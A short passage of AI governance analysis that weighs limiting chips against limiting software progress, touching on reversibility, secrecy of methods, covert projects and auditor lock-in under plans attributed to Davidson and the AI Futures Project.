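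That argument leaves out how hard it would be to reverse software progress. Governments could destroy chips, though it would be painful. If they let software advance and later regretted it, they would have to undo a development that Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse. Limiting chips first keeps one option open, but it risks permanently losing the option to hold back software unless the new methods stay secret.

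Secrecy would make Davidson's approach harder to inspect. Plan A can publish its methods because it tries to develop few new ones. A plan that relied on better methods would have to keep them from covert projects, and by the AI Futures Project's guesses, only the option that locks researchers in would come close to doing that. Foreign auditors would have to stay locked in too, and their governments would have to trust the little information the auditors could send out.
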